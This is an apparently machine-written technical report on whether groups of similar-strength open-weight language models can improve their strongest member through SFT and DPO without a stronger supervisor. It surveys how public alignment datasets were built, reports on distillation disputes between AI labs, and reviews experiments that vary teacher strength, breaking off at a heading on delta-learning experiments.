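# Can mixed open models improve themselves without a stronger supervisor?

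## Alignment data, supervisor models and the question

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in September 2026, illustrates the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, with only pretraining, completes it with George W. Bush's name, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been post-trained, gives Bush's name and dates in office and stops.

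Much of post-training uses alignment data, which consists of example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. People once supplied nearly all of this data, but other language models, usually stronger than the one being trained, now write or judge a large part of it. A developer who has no access to a stronger model, or who already has the strongest one, can't rely on this method. They might instead use a pool, which is a group of models of similar strength that write and judge the data together. Pools are easy to assemble from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The question is whether a pool can improve even its best member.

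### Training on answers and on preferences

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI trained the model first on answers that people had written, then on people's comparisons of model outputs. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Most chat requests have no such check, so training for them still depends on example answers and preferences.

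Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the training on example answers. It minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example answer, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such pairs. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that dataset, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces exactly $y$ after $x$. Lowering the loss makes the example answers more probable. The loss doesn't depend on the quality of $y$, so a model that minimized it perfectly would reproduce its examples, including their mistakes.

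Preference training needs a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a real case. The prompt asks for three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B gives three near-identical lines about the money supply, while Vicuna-13B gives a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 picks Vicuna's answer as the better one. Zheng and colleagues were comparing finished models, but preference datasets consist of records in the same form.

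The label is sensible but slightly wrong. GPT-4 described Vicuna's answer as accurate, but according to that answer, bond purchases raise interest rates, when they normally lower them. Training on this record would favour both the fuller answer and its economic error.

One way to use such labels is to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring $y_w$ equals $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers fit the scores by maximizing the probability of the labels they have:

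$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model. That copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The penalized problem has an exact solution $\pi^*$, and rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of that ideal model:

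$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

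$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w-d_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $d_w=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, and $d_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer.

At the start, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so $d_w$ and $d_l$ are both zero, $\sigma(0)=0.5$, and the loss on any pair is about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3, $d_w-d_l$ is 5. With $\beta=0.1$, the number inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.47. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight in the next update.

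In the standard procedure, developers first run SFT. They then sample two answers per prompt from the resulting model, obtain a label, and run DPO. The label only marks which of the two answers is better, so if both are poor, the chosen answer is poor even with a perfect judge.

### Teacher, judge and evaluator

A strong model can enter this process in three places, which Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, kept apart:

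- A teacher writes the example answers for SFT.
- A judge (Sharma and colleagues say "critic") decides which answer in a training pair is better.
- An evaluator compares the finished model's answers with some standard and produces a score.

Teachers and judges are supervisor models because their output is used in training. The model that learns from them is the student. An evaluator only measures the student's performance, so an experiment can keep GPT-4 out of its training data but still use it to score the student. However, if the developers use those scores to decide which data or which version of the student to keep, the evaluator also influences training.

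The same model often fills more than one of these roles. Sharma and colleagues deliberately used one model as both judge and evaluator, to give preference training its best chance. In other experiments, the overlap makes the results harder to interpret. A student that trains on GPT-4's preferences and then scores well with GPT-4 may have improved, or may have learned to match GPT-4's preferences.

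### The bottleneck argument

The worry about stronger supervisors comes down to four premises:

1. Human alignment data is costly, so models supply much of it. (Empirical.)
2. A student tends to be limited by the quality of its supervisor. (Empirical.)
3. Access to the strongest models is restricted. (Empirical.)
4. The strongest model has no stronger model above it. (True by definition.)

If all four hold, a developer without access to the strongest models will tend to stay behind them, and whoever builds the strongest model cannot use this method to build a stronger one. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, asking how models can keep improving once they match their supervisors.

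There is good evidence that preference data costs much less when models make it. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) price a human preference sample at about $1.30, a deliberately low estimate, and a sample written and labelled by open-weight models at one to two cents. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on equal dollar amounts of each. On helpfulness, model-made data matched or beat human data at every budget where both could be tested, up to $1,000. Human data overtook it only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarization, human data never caught up. Lambert gives similar figures of a dollar or more for a human preference, sometimes above ten, and under a cent for a model's. Lambert also reports that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so the premise can't be stronger than "much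 of it".

Sharma and colleagues found evidence that students depend on their supervisors. When they trained students on GPT-3.5's answers, adding preference training with GPT-4 as judge could raise win rates by more than ten percentage points. Students trained on GPT-4's answers without the preference stage did as well or better, and adding GPT-4's judgements to their training brought little or no further gain. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from making up for a weak teacher. Banerjee and colleagues reported a compatible result. Their gains from model-made data flattened out well before $1,000, which they attributed to the quality of the data, all of it from one 8-billion-parameter writer and one judge. But both results concern single teachers, and neither shows that a student's ceiling is exactly its teacher's level, so "tends to" is the right strength for the premise.

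Restricted access is the least well documented of the three empirical premises. Lambert describes labs that train a large model, keep it internal and use it to make their other models stronger. Nobody outside can get training answers from such a model. Access to models on sale is less restricted, and Lambert calls it common practice to train open models on answers from closed ones. Some organizations still avoid doing so. Sharma and colleagues note that the Toyota Research Institute, where several of them worked, uses no data from OpenAI or Anthropic internally. Banerjee and colleagues avoided closed models because a provider can change the model halfway through a study.

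The last premise needs no evidence, but it is narrow because "strongest" refers only to overall ranking. The top-ranked model can still give a worse answer to a particular prompt than a lower-ranked one, and a pool of models could exploit those cases if something in it can recognize them.

The argument covers only supervision from stronger models, so developers have other options. They can pay people to supervise, train on problems with checkable answers, or give a model extra information and let it teach itself. Lambert's example of the last is Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor. When a judge model detects a known kind of bug in Composer's work, it inserts a hint, and Composer is trained to behave without the hint as it does with it.

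### What counts as self-improvement

This report needs a strict definition of self-improvement, because a loose one would allow a stronger supervisor. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuing human annotation and builds on its own earlier rounds. They explicitly allow teacher models, reward models and other outside components, so a weak model that trains repeatedly on GPT-4's answers could qualify if the process is automatic.

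Here, self-improvement means training that uses only a pool's own answers and judgements and lifts its best member above that member's starting level. Raising a weaker member or the average does not count. One successful round is enough. The definition covers only the new training, so members may have learned from a stronger model earlier. That inherited supervision is a separate complication.

Training a student on a stronger model's output is usually called distillation, and it is easy to confuse with self-improvement when the teachers are open models. *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports both. The researchers used Mixture-of-Agents, a system in which several models answer and one combines their answers, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its score on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 22.33 to 57.23. This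 is a useful way to get a good small model, but it is distillation, since even the smallest of the open-weight teachers had 27 billion parameters to the student's 8 billion. Only a separate experiment bears on self-improvement, because it trained the strongest member of a pool on that pool's own output.

### The chat benchmarks

Wang and colleagues, like many others in this field, rely on three benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the evaluator.

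| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 instructions | 500 difficult user requests | 80 two-turn questions |
| Reference model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4 | None |
| Usual evaluator | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| Score | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average mark out of 10 |

On the first two, the evaluator sees the student's answer beside the reference model's and states which it prefers. AlpacaEval 2 controls for length because evaluators tend to favor long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. The paper corrects for this with a regression that predicts each preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty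 of the instruction. The win rate is then recomputed with the length difference set to zero. With this correction, the same changes to the prompt moved the win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

The benchmarks are reasonably good at measuring which chat answers people prefer. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. But agreement dropped to about 70% when the two models were close in quality. This is a problem for measuring self-improvement, where the gain may be small.

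None of the three benchmarks tests safety. Zheng and colleagues say that their study "largely neglects safety", and AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard* carries the same warning. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) selected Arena-Hard's prompts for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and technical accuracy, but not for safety. Higher chat scores don't necessarily mean a safer model. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found no correlation between the preferences of language-model judges and concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following. The judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy or safety.

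## How public alignment datasets were made

Public datasets are useful for checking how much alignment data comes from stronger models, because their creators usually name the models they used. The prompts, answers and judgements in a dataset can each come from a different source.

### From Self-Instruct to UltraChat

The method behind many of these datasets was first used without a stronger model. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had only been pretrained, and 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates had written. At each step, the researchers showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six human-written and two from earlier steps, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new instructions. After filtering out near-duplicates and malformed examples, the researchers had about 52,000 instructions with 82,000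 worked examples, and they fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found an acceptable answer in only 58% of them. Training on the data still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. An early InstructGPT model, which had learned from human annotators, scored 40.8.

This is close to self-improvement with a pool of one model, apart from the 175 human-written tasks. But GPT-3 at first usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text without stopping at the right point, so much of the gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like. A model that has already been post-trained can't make that gain again.

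The same researchers also tried a stronger teacher. They kept the prompts but had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 rewrite the answers, then trained GPT-3 on the resulting dataset. This model did 10% better in human evaluation than the GPT-3 trained on its own answers.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used the stronger teacher from the start. It began with the same 175 seed tasks, but text-davinci-003 wrote both the new instructions and the answers. The resulting 52,000 examples cost less than $500, and fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on them to make the Alpaca model cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the authors, the Alpaca model won 90 times and its teacher won 89 times. The test was small and covered everyday requests such as emails and social media posts, so it doesn't show that the two models were equally capable. The Alpaca model also picked up its teacher's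 style, and its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's.

Other developers got their prompts from real users. ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. A group of university researchers collected about 70,000 of these conversations for LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) and trained LLaMA models on them, but didn't release the data. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), later projects mostly used a community reproduction.

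Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, replaced the human users as well. Their dataset, UltraChat, has about 1.5 million dialogues between two instances of ChatGPT, with one playing the user. ChatGPT also proposed 30 broad topics, split each into 30 to 50 subtopics and wrote questions about them. Other dialogues started from Wikidata entries or passages of web text. The simulated user tended to start behaving like an assistant, so the researchers added prompts that gave it different personalities.

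To test the data, the researchers trained LLaMA-13B on it and had ChatGPT score the model's answers, largely to questions written by GPT-4. The model beat the other open models in that test, but ChatGPT had also been its teacher.

### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

All of these datasets hold example answers for SFT. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known public preference dataset of the period. It took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including ShareGPT and UltraChat, and collected one answer to each prompt from each of four models drawn at random from a pool of 17.

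GPT-4 then scored the four answers together. Using written standards, it rated each one from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and explained each rating. It also wrote a separate critique of each answer.

The bottleneck argument calls for a different kind of pool. This one ranged from Pythia-12B, a fairly weak open model, to GPT-4. Cui and colleagues wanted this spread, along with models of different sizes from the same family, so that no writing style would always go with good or bad answers. GPT-4 was both the strongest writer and the judge, so it presumably marked one of its own answers on roughly a quarter of the prompts.

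Closed models also had more influence on the answers than their number suggests. Only three of the 17 models were closed (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard), but four models were drawn at random for each prompt, so about 58% of prompts should have at least one answer from these three. At least four of the open models (Alpaca, Vicuna and two UltraLM models) had been trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Counting these four as well raises the figure to about 91%.

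In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) showed how well a small model could perform when trained on such data. They ran SFT on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, using about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, using the answer with the highest average score as the chosen answer and one of the other three, picked at random, as the rejected answer. Neither step needed new human annotation.

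Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, while Llama 2 Chat 70B, which is ten times larger and which Meta had aligned with a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. Zephyr's supervisors scored higher, with GPT-3.5 at 7.94 and GPT-4 at 8.99. Zephyr also inherited some odd habits. After the first round of SFT on UltraChat, it would begin with "I don't have personal experiences" when asked how to clean a car, and the researchers had to filter such answers out of the data.

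Some developers build preference datasets without a judge, assuming that the stronger model's answer is better. In Intel's Orca DPO pairs, an example given in *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the chosen answer always comes from GPT-4 and the rejected one from LLaMA-13B.

### Tülu 3

Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a later and much larger recipe for post-training Llama 3.1, documented in unusual detail. For SFT, Tülu 3 generally kept existing answers written by people or frontier models. GPT-4o usually wrote new answers for prompts that had none or had one from a weaker model.

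They also made new prompts for skills they wanted to strengthen. They gave GPT-4o a short description of a person, such as a machine learning researcher, and had it write a task suited to that person. GPT-4o then wrote the solutions to the math problems, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs.

Tülu 3's preference data followed UltraFeedback's design with a newer pool of models. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers on the same four qualities. For some prompts, one of the answers came from the Tülu 3 model after SFT. Including these answers raised the average score over using only other models' answers.

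The team left out ShareGPT, including the part of it in UltraFeedback, because its users had never agreed to have their conversations used for training. They replaced it with the GPT-4-answered portion of WildChat, another collection of real conversations. They objected to how ShareGPT had obtained its conversations, but not to answers from a closed model.

### Human data and Constitutional AI

Other developers did without a stronger model, mostly by relying on people. The largest volunteer effort was OpenAssistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, played the assistant, and rated and ranked each other's replies. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages. About 5% of the messages are labelled as synthetic, and the researchers concede that some volunteers may have pasted in other machine-written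 text. A small number of very active contributors wrote much of the data.

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets combine model-written answers with human judgements. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an in-house model with 43 billion parameters wrote four answers per prompt, and about 200 people rated them. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used about 1,000 annotators for 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Annotators' agreement on helpfulness started at 0.465 and reached 0.706 only after extensive review, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

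The third set, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), is closer to the idea of a mixed pool. It took its answers from 17 models whose licences allow commercial use, and aimed to exclude any text written by ChatGPT, including earlier turns in a conversation. This is a precedent for using a mixed pool without a stronger model as judge, but it relied on people to judge the answers.

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, needs far fewer human judgements. As *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains, people wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, and the model did the rest of the first stage itself:

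1. A model that has already learned to be helpful answers a prompt, even if the answer is harmful.
2. The same model criticizes its answer in the light of one of the principles.
3. It rewrites the answer to meet the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat with other principles.
4. The developers run SFT on the revised answers, starting again from the pretrained model.

A second stage uses a model's preferences between answers, in place of human labels for harmlessness, to train a reward model.

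This method is the clearest counterexample among the well-known ones because no stronger model takes part. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that it made models substantially less harmful but less helpful. On Llama 3 8B, the synthetic data could cause model collapse, a decline in quality from training on model-made text. A model has to be fairly capable before its criticism of itself is useful. Developers still use written principles. For example, the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its model Apertus with a set based on Swiss constitutional values.

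### How much came from closed models

The table shows who supplied each part of the main public datasets.

| Dataset | Prompts | Answers | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, from 175 human tasks | GPT-3 | None |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, from the same 175 tasks | text-davinci-003 | None |
| ShareGPT (Vicuna's version) | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | None |
| UltraChat | ChatGPT, partly from web text and Wikidata | ChatGPT | None |
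| UltraFeedback | Six public datasets | Pool of 17 models | GPT-4 |
| Zephyr's training data | UltraChat and UltraFeedback | ChatGPT for SFT, the UltraFeedback pool for DPO | GPT-4 |
| Tülu 3 | Public datasets and GPT-4o | People, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude and others for SFT; a pool including Tülu 3 for DPO | GPT-4o |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Volunteers | Volunteers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | An earlier HelpSteer3 dataset | Pool of 17 models | Paid annotators |

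In 2023, Kilcher and colleagues wrote that most openly available datasets consisted of synthetic instructions from language models, but gave no percentage. Sharma and colleagues found that the common SFT datasets contained "substantial amounts" of GPT-3.5 output and that GPT-4 supplied the judgements in newer preference data.

Tülu 3's SFT mix has 939,344 prompts. GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the answers in its WildChat portion, its persona-based tasks and a safety set called WildGuardMix. By the published counts, these contain about 435,000 prompts, or roughly 46% of the mix. The total share of model-written answers is probably higher, because some of the other datasets also contain them. OpenAssistant and No Robots, two sets of human-written conversations, supply less than 2% of the prompts.

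Indirect influence is harder to count. Wang, Chen and colleagues list the safety dataset BeaverTails as generated by a single open model with 7 billion parameters, but that model was Alpaca, which had been trained on outputs from text-davinci-003. Cleaning can also hide where an answer came from. The Tülu 3 team deleted messages with words such as "OpenAI" and answers that mentioned models or their developers. This stops a model trained on the data from identifying itself as ChatGPT, but it also removes the most obvious evidence of which model wrote the text.

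### Limits on access

Closed providers have long restricted this use of their models. Taori and colleagues barred commercial use of Alpaca in 2023, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models. Liu reported in the 2026 CNN article *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that most leading closed providers explicitly ban distillation. Anthropic is one of them, and it doesn't offer Claude in China.

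Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Closed providers often hide this text or show only a summary, so a student model can learn from the answers but not from the full reasoning.

Disputes over these limits mostly involve Chinese developers. In 2025, after DeepSeek released a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence of improper distillation. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs.

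Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that labs routinely use on their own models, but objected to competitors using it without permission.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports Anthropic's allegations that MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write out its reasoning step by step and grade answers against a rubric, which would make Claude a judge as well as a teacher. Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.

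According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026), Anthropic identified the labs from IP addresses, metadata, patterns of behaviour and reports from other companies. Outsiders can't easily check such evidence. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it used the case to argue for chip export controls, which it had long supported. When Liu's report appeared, DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations. CNN had asked all three companies about Anthropic's allegations, but the report included no reply from them.

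The accusations widened in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency issued an advisory on September 8, and that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. Anthropic separately said that seven Chinese labs were targeting Claude. On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

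### Common practice and necessity

These records are good evidence that training on stronger models' output is common, but much weaker evidence that it is necessary. Anthropic argued that the Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but a count of exchanges can't establish that unless we also know how good the same models would have been without Claude's answers.

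Developers may choose a strong closed model because nothing else works, or because it is cheap and easy to use. The second explanation fits Tülu 3's choice of judge better. The team had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a student on each set of labels. The students' average scores were 57.3 with GPT-4o as judge, 57.2 with the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B. The team chose GPT-4o for its ease of use, price and speed.

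So the team didn't need a closed judge, but it may still have needed one stronger than the student. It ran most of its preference-data experiments on a student with 8 billion parameters, so even the smaller Llama judge was probably much more capable than the student.

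## Experiments that change the strength of the supervisor

The most direct way to test whether a student needs a stronger supervisor is to change only the supervisor. The Tülu 3 team did this with judges. Other researchers have done it with teachers, and some have tried supervisors weaker than the student.

### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude as supervisors

Sharma and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. Their models are long out of date, but the design is still instructive. They took prompts from ShareGPT, collected answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, and trained a range of pretrained models in three ways:

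- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 or Claude as the judge.
- SFT on GPT-4's or Claude's answers to all the prompts.

In the second method, SFT used only a tenth of the prompts because using more made little difference. Llama 7B improved quickly on the first examples and barely after that. Each DPO pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student, which worked better than the usual two from the student.

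The bottleneck argument draws on the paper's main finding that plain SFT on GPT-4's answers did at least as well as SFT on GPT-3.5's answers followed by AI feedback. This also held with Claude in place of GPT-4, and for every pretrained model tested.

Sharma and colleagues suggest an explanation, using a toy problem with 100 possible answers of known quality. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. SFT on the teacher's answers brings a model close to the teacher's level. Feedback on 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers also improves it, but leaves it well below the teacher, even though the labels reflect the answers' true quality. The student almost never produces an excellent answer for the judge to reward. If the pairs included answers above the 80th percentile, feedback could in principle take the student past its teacher.

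The judge was also the evaluator, which should have helped the students trained on its preferences, so the success of plain SFT is more convincing. But the same model also wrote the answers for the winning SFT runs, and an evaluator may favour answers that resemble its own. Some of the advantage of a strong teacher may come from this resemblance. The Claude experiment doesn't rule this out, because Claude was both teacher and evaluator there.

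In a smaller test, by contrast, the student's own ability mattered far more than whose answers it trained on. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of two students, so that each trained on pairs containing the other's answers. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with its own data and 68.5% with data from Llama 7B, a much weaker model. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral's.

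### When a stronger teacher gives a worse student

GPT-4 was a better teacher than GPT-3.5, but later studies with more teachers found many cases where the stronger model was not the better teacher. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions. It used SFT to train five pretrained students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each model's answers separately, then averaged the students' scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

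The best teachers were Gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Gemma-2-9b-it taught almost every student better than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did. Llama 3.1 70B was also a better teacher than Llama 3.1 405B, and Qwen2.5 7B was a better teacher than Qwen2.5 32B.

In a separate comparison of seven teachers for the same 4-billion-parameter student, GPT-4 came last. The student averaged 5.7 with GPT-4 as its teacher, against 14.9 with Gemma-2-9b-it and 16.2 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues suspect that the evaluators gave lower scores because GPT-4's answers were shorter. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 also came last on the length-controlled win rate.

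Their explanation for the reversals within model families is compatibility. A college textbook may be excellent and still be a bad choice for a child in primary school. They measure compatibility by the loss of the untrained student on the teacher's answers, which is high when the student finds the answers improbable. They then combine it with quality in a single score:

$$\text{CAR}=\frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

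Here $r$ is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's answers, $L$ is the student's average loss on them, and $\beta$ is 3. Suppose one teacher's answers have a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.5, and another's have a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.4. The first teacher gets 10/2.5 = 4.0 and the second gets 9/2.2 = 4.1, so the teacher with slightly worse but easier answers scores higher.

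Considering compatibility as well as quality only slightly improves the prediction of how teachers rank, though. The formula's ranking of teachers had an average correlation of 0.89 with their actual ranking, where 1 is perfect, while the reward alone, from the same reward model, reached 0.87. So better answers did generally make better students, and the reversals are exceptions.

Students also tended to learn better from teachers in their own model family. Gemma 2 2B did best with answers from Gemma-2-2b-it, the same model after Google's post-training. Xu and colleagues point out that this has no practical use, since anyone with access to the post-trained model could use it instead.

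Reasoning models show a similar pattern. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of 31,600 worked solutions, varying the teacher model that wrote them. With math questions, the student averaged 44.2 on eight benchmarks when QwQ-32B was the teacher and 41.6 when DeepSeek-R1 was. With code questions, the averages were 44.2 and 42.3. Yet DeepSeek-R1 is the better model overall and beats QwQ-32B by 23% on JEEBench, a set of difficult science and math problems. QwQ and the student both come from Alibaba's Qwen team, so this could be another case of a student learning best from a teacher in its own model family.

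A weaker teacher isn't always good enough. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, gave averages of only about 30 in the same experiment.

Both studies are useful for choosing among available teachers, but they provide little evidence about whether models can improve without a stronger one. QwQ-32B is far more capable than a 7-billion-parameter student. Xu and colleagues' teachers had all been post-trained, while their students had only been pretrained.

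### Students stronger than their teacher

In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong pretrained models on labels from weaker models, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong models usually did better than their weaker supervisors, which the researchers called weak-to-strong generalization, but they did worse than strong models trained on correct labels.

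The usual explanation is that the student already has the ability it needs from pretraining and mainly learns from the labels which task to do. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats the effect as drawing out latent knowledge, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies the role of pretraining. Other researchers have tried to make weak labels more useful by learning when to trust the weak teacher (*Trust Functions*, 2026) or by combining several weak supervisors.

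Beating a weak supervisor is easier than self-improvement. Burns and colleagues compared the student model with its weaker teacher, and started from models that had only been pretrained. As with GPT-3 in Self-Instruct, part of the gain may therefore come from learning what kind of answer is wanted, which the best model in a pool has already learned.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tried weak teachers during pretraining itself. Besides predicting the next token of the text, their students learned to match the probabilities that a teacher gave to every possible next token:

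$$\mathcal{L}=(1-m)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+m\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

The weight $m$ sets how much the student follows the teacher instead of the text. Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens. They paired each with a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens.

Most of the weaker teachers helped. One with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks by an average of 1.3% in relative terms, or about half a percentage point over the student's baseline of 40.1%. A teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed raised it by 1.5%. Only the two smallest teachers, when trained on 10 billion tokens, made the student worse on every measure.

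Here too, the strongest teachers weren't the best. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one with 1.7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 4.3%, and the one with 8 billion raised it by only 2.8%.

Lu and Liu trained each student with six values of $m$ and reported the best, which makes small improvements look somewhat larger than they are. The students also had real text to learn from throughout. Students with weaker teachers did best when they mostly followed the text, and following the teacher alone was generally worse than following both. Alignment data for chat has no equivalent source of correct answers.

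*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) uses no post-trained teacher. Given a fixed amount of human text, a model generates more text and trains on it to improve its pretraining. The method still needs human-written text to start from.

### Delta learning

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference pair can be useful training data even if both answers are poor. On this view, a student can learn from the difference in quality between the two answers, called the delta, even if it could already write something better than either.

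More precisely, let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs with $\mu(x,y_w)>\mu(x,y_l)$ for which preference training takes the student beyond $\mu(x,y_w)$, even though SFT on the chosen answer $y_w$ doesn't help because the student is already at least that good.

#### Two small experiments

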